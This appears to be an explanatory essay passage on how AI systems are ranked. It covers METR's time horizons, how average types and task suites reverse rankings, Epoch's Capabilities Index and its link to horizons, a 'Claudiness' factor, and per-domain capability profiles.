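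The type of average matters too. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 482 minutes for X and 150 for Y. X is well ahead because its 16-hour horizon makes up almost all of its total. The geometric mean has the advantage that its ranking doesn't depend on how fast people work in each domain. If people took 20 times as long over computer-use tasks, both systems' geometric means would rise by the same factor, but Y would overtake X on the ordinary average.

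No set of weights is right for everyone. A company that mostly writes code would prefer X, and one that mostly processes expense claims on screen would prefer Y. Neither average is much use for a job that requires both kinds of work. If the job is to write a program and then spend an hour entering the results into a website, X will usually fail at the website, however good its program is.

A single horizon figure ranks AI systems for work with the same mix of tasks as the tests. METR's horizon can rank one system above another for software work, but using it to rank general ability implicitly gives computer use almost no weight.

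### Changing the mix of tasks

The same problem arises within software. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 53 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). This apparent reversal depended on which tasks METR had included. On the enlarged suite, Opus led at both success rates, though only by 42 minutes to 41 at 80%.

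Changing the suite can also create or remove a gap between systems. On the earlier suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 9 minutes, compared with about 5 for the March version. On the enlarged suite, both had horizons of about 4 minutes. METR reports a drop of 57% for the November version and 35% for the March version.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Without the public tasks, it would be about 1.2 times as long, assuming Gemini's horizon stayed the same.

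METR's confidence intervals do not directly show how secure a ranking is, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each system. To test a ranking, a researcher would draw one sample of tasks, calculate two systems' horizons on it, and repeat this thousands of times. If Opus came out ahead in 95% of the draws, its lead would be fairly secure.

### Agreement between benchmarks

All these reversals involve pairs of systems that are fairly close or have very different strengths. The case for one scale is that such pairs are exceptions, because a system that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

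Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same language models, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks give the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though its description of the analysis reverses these two figures. Either way, whether two benchmarks cover the same subject makes only a modest difference to how closely their rankings agree.

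Even with a correlation of 0.73, the two benchmarks can order many pairs of systems differently. If scores follow a bell curve, two systems picked at random will be in opposite orders on the two benchmarks about 23% of the time.

The agreement is probably weaker among the systems a buyer would compare. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2, released in 2019. Two benchmarks that cover only models from the past few months have fewer such easy comparisons and may disagree more often.

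### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version drew on nearly 40 benchmarks. The method resembles item-response theory, but it estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark rather than each task.

Systems can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. If models P and Q were both tested on one benchmark, and Q and R on another, Q's results link the two benchmarks and place P and R on the same scale. This lets Epoch AI compare models from different years, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

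Epoch's index has no natural unit. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and could have chosen any other two numbers. A reader can tell what work a model with a score of 150 can do only by comparing that score with others, whereas a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. But the index can include any benchmark scored from 0 to 1, even if nobody has timed people on it.

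Epoch computes its index by fitting all the results together, so adding a model or benchmark can shift older models' scores even when their own results haven't changed. METR's standard method fits each system separately, so adding a system doesn't change the others' horizons.

#### How closely the index and horizons agree

When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam applied this rule to the 80% horizon. Under the rule, a system ten points ahead of another should have a horizon four times as long.

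The two measures also give similar rates of progress. Epoch AI reports that the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If every five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate on the enlarged suite for systems since 2023. This is weak confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

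The speed-up in 2024 is better evidence, since each measure shows it without any conversion. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. In METR's data, time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The measures differ on when progress accelerated and by how much, and shared habits in building benchmarks could have affected both.

For individual systems, the five-point rule can be far off. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 on the index and o3 scores 147.1, which implies that o3's horizon is 1.8 times as long. METR's 80% horizons for them are about 6 and 24 minutes, a factor of four. Even with o1 at the low end of Epoch's 90% interval and o3 at the high end of its interval, the rule gives a factor of less than three. The rule is more accurate from o3 to GPT-5, predicting growth by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.3 in METR's figures.

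Researchers nevertheless use the conversion for systems that METR has not measured. Anthropic reports a version of the index that adds results from its internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistician Alexander Barry extracted the scores from Anthropic's published plot and converted them to time horizons. According to Naam, a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The enlarged suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it cannot test that estimate.

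The conversion can also overstate a model's software horizon. If a company improved a model only at mathematics, the model's general index would rise and so would its predicted software horizon, even if it could not do longer software tasks than before.

### What a single factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the variation in benchmark scores one number can explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

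The main component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model scores highly on it by doing well across the benchmarks. That fits the idea of a general capability. But many models had not taken every benchmark, and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Another component was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, such as office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

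This pattern could explain a disagreement between the index and METR's chart. In March 2025, a month after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on the index for reasoning models, which covers a broad collection of benchmarks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on long software tasks, with a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original suite, compared with 40 minutes for a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

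Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie AI capability. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single general factor. Such results depend on whether the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that do this for people, and AI systems may need different ones.

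#### A shared ability or a shared training programme

A dominant general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to develop each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

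If one ability lies behind all the scores, the leading system in software will probably also lead in a domain that nobody has tested. If companies develop each ability separately, the ranking will carry over only when the leading company has also trained its system for that domain. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could only play Go.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A more direct test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no company had trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would favour a single underlying ability. Epoch points out that outsiders cannot easily design such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

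### Reporting a profile instead

The alternative to one figure is a profile, which lists a system's horizon in each domain. METR took this approach in its 2025 study of different domains, plotting a separate trend for each benchmark instead of averaging them. A profile for X would read "16 hours in software, 4 minutes in computer use", and readers could weight the domains themselves.

A profile still ranks two systems when one has the longer horizon in every domain. Otherwise it leaves them unranked, which is the correct result for X and Y. Unranked pairs become more common as domains are added. If two systems are equally likely to lead in each domain, independently of the other domains, the chance that one of them leads in every domain is 50% with two domains and about 6% with five. A strong general factor makes it more likely that one system leads in every domain, especially when the two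 were released years apart.

Profiles are harder to produce than single figures. Each domain needs its own human completion times, which METR could not find for video. The same system also has to take every test, but Epoch AI notes that most models have results on only some benchmarks. Each entry in a profile can also hide differences within a domain, such as those between hacking exercises and machine-learning problems in METR's suite.

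Epoch publishes profiles with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does mathematics as well as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Readers can therefore compare the scores within a profile and see that mathematics is a relative strength of that model.

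A model's horizons in different domains do not show where it is more capable, because a longer horizon in one domain may only reflect how slowly people work there. Epoch's mathematics score shows only how a model compares with other AI systems, so an employer who wants to know whether the model can take over a two-day job still needs to know how long people take to do that kind of work.
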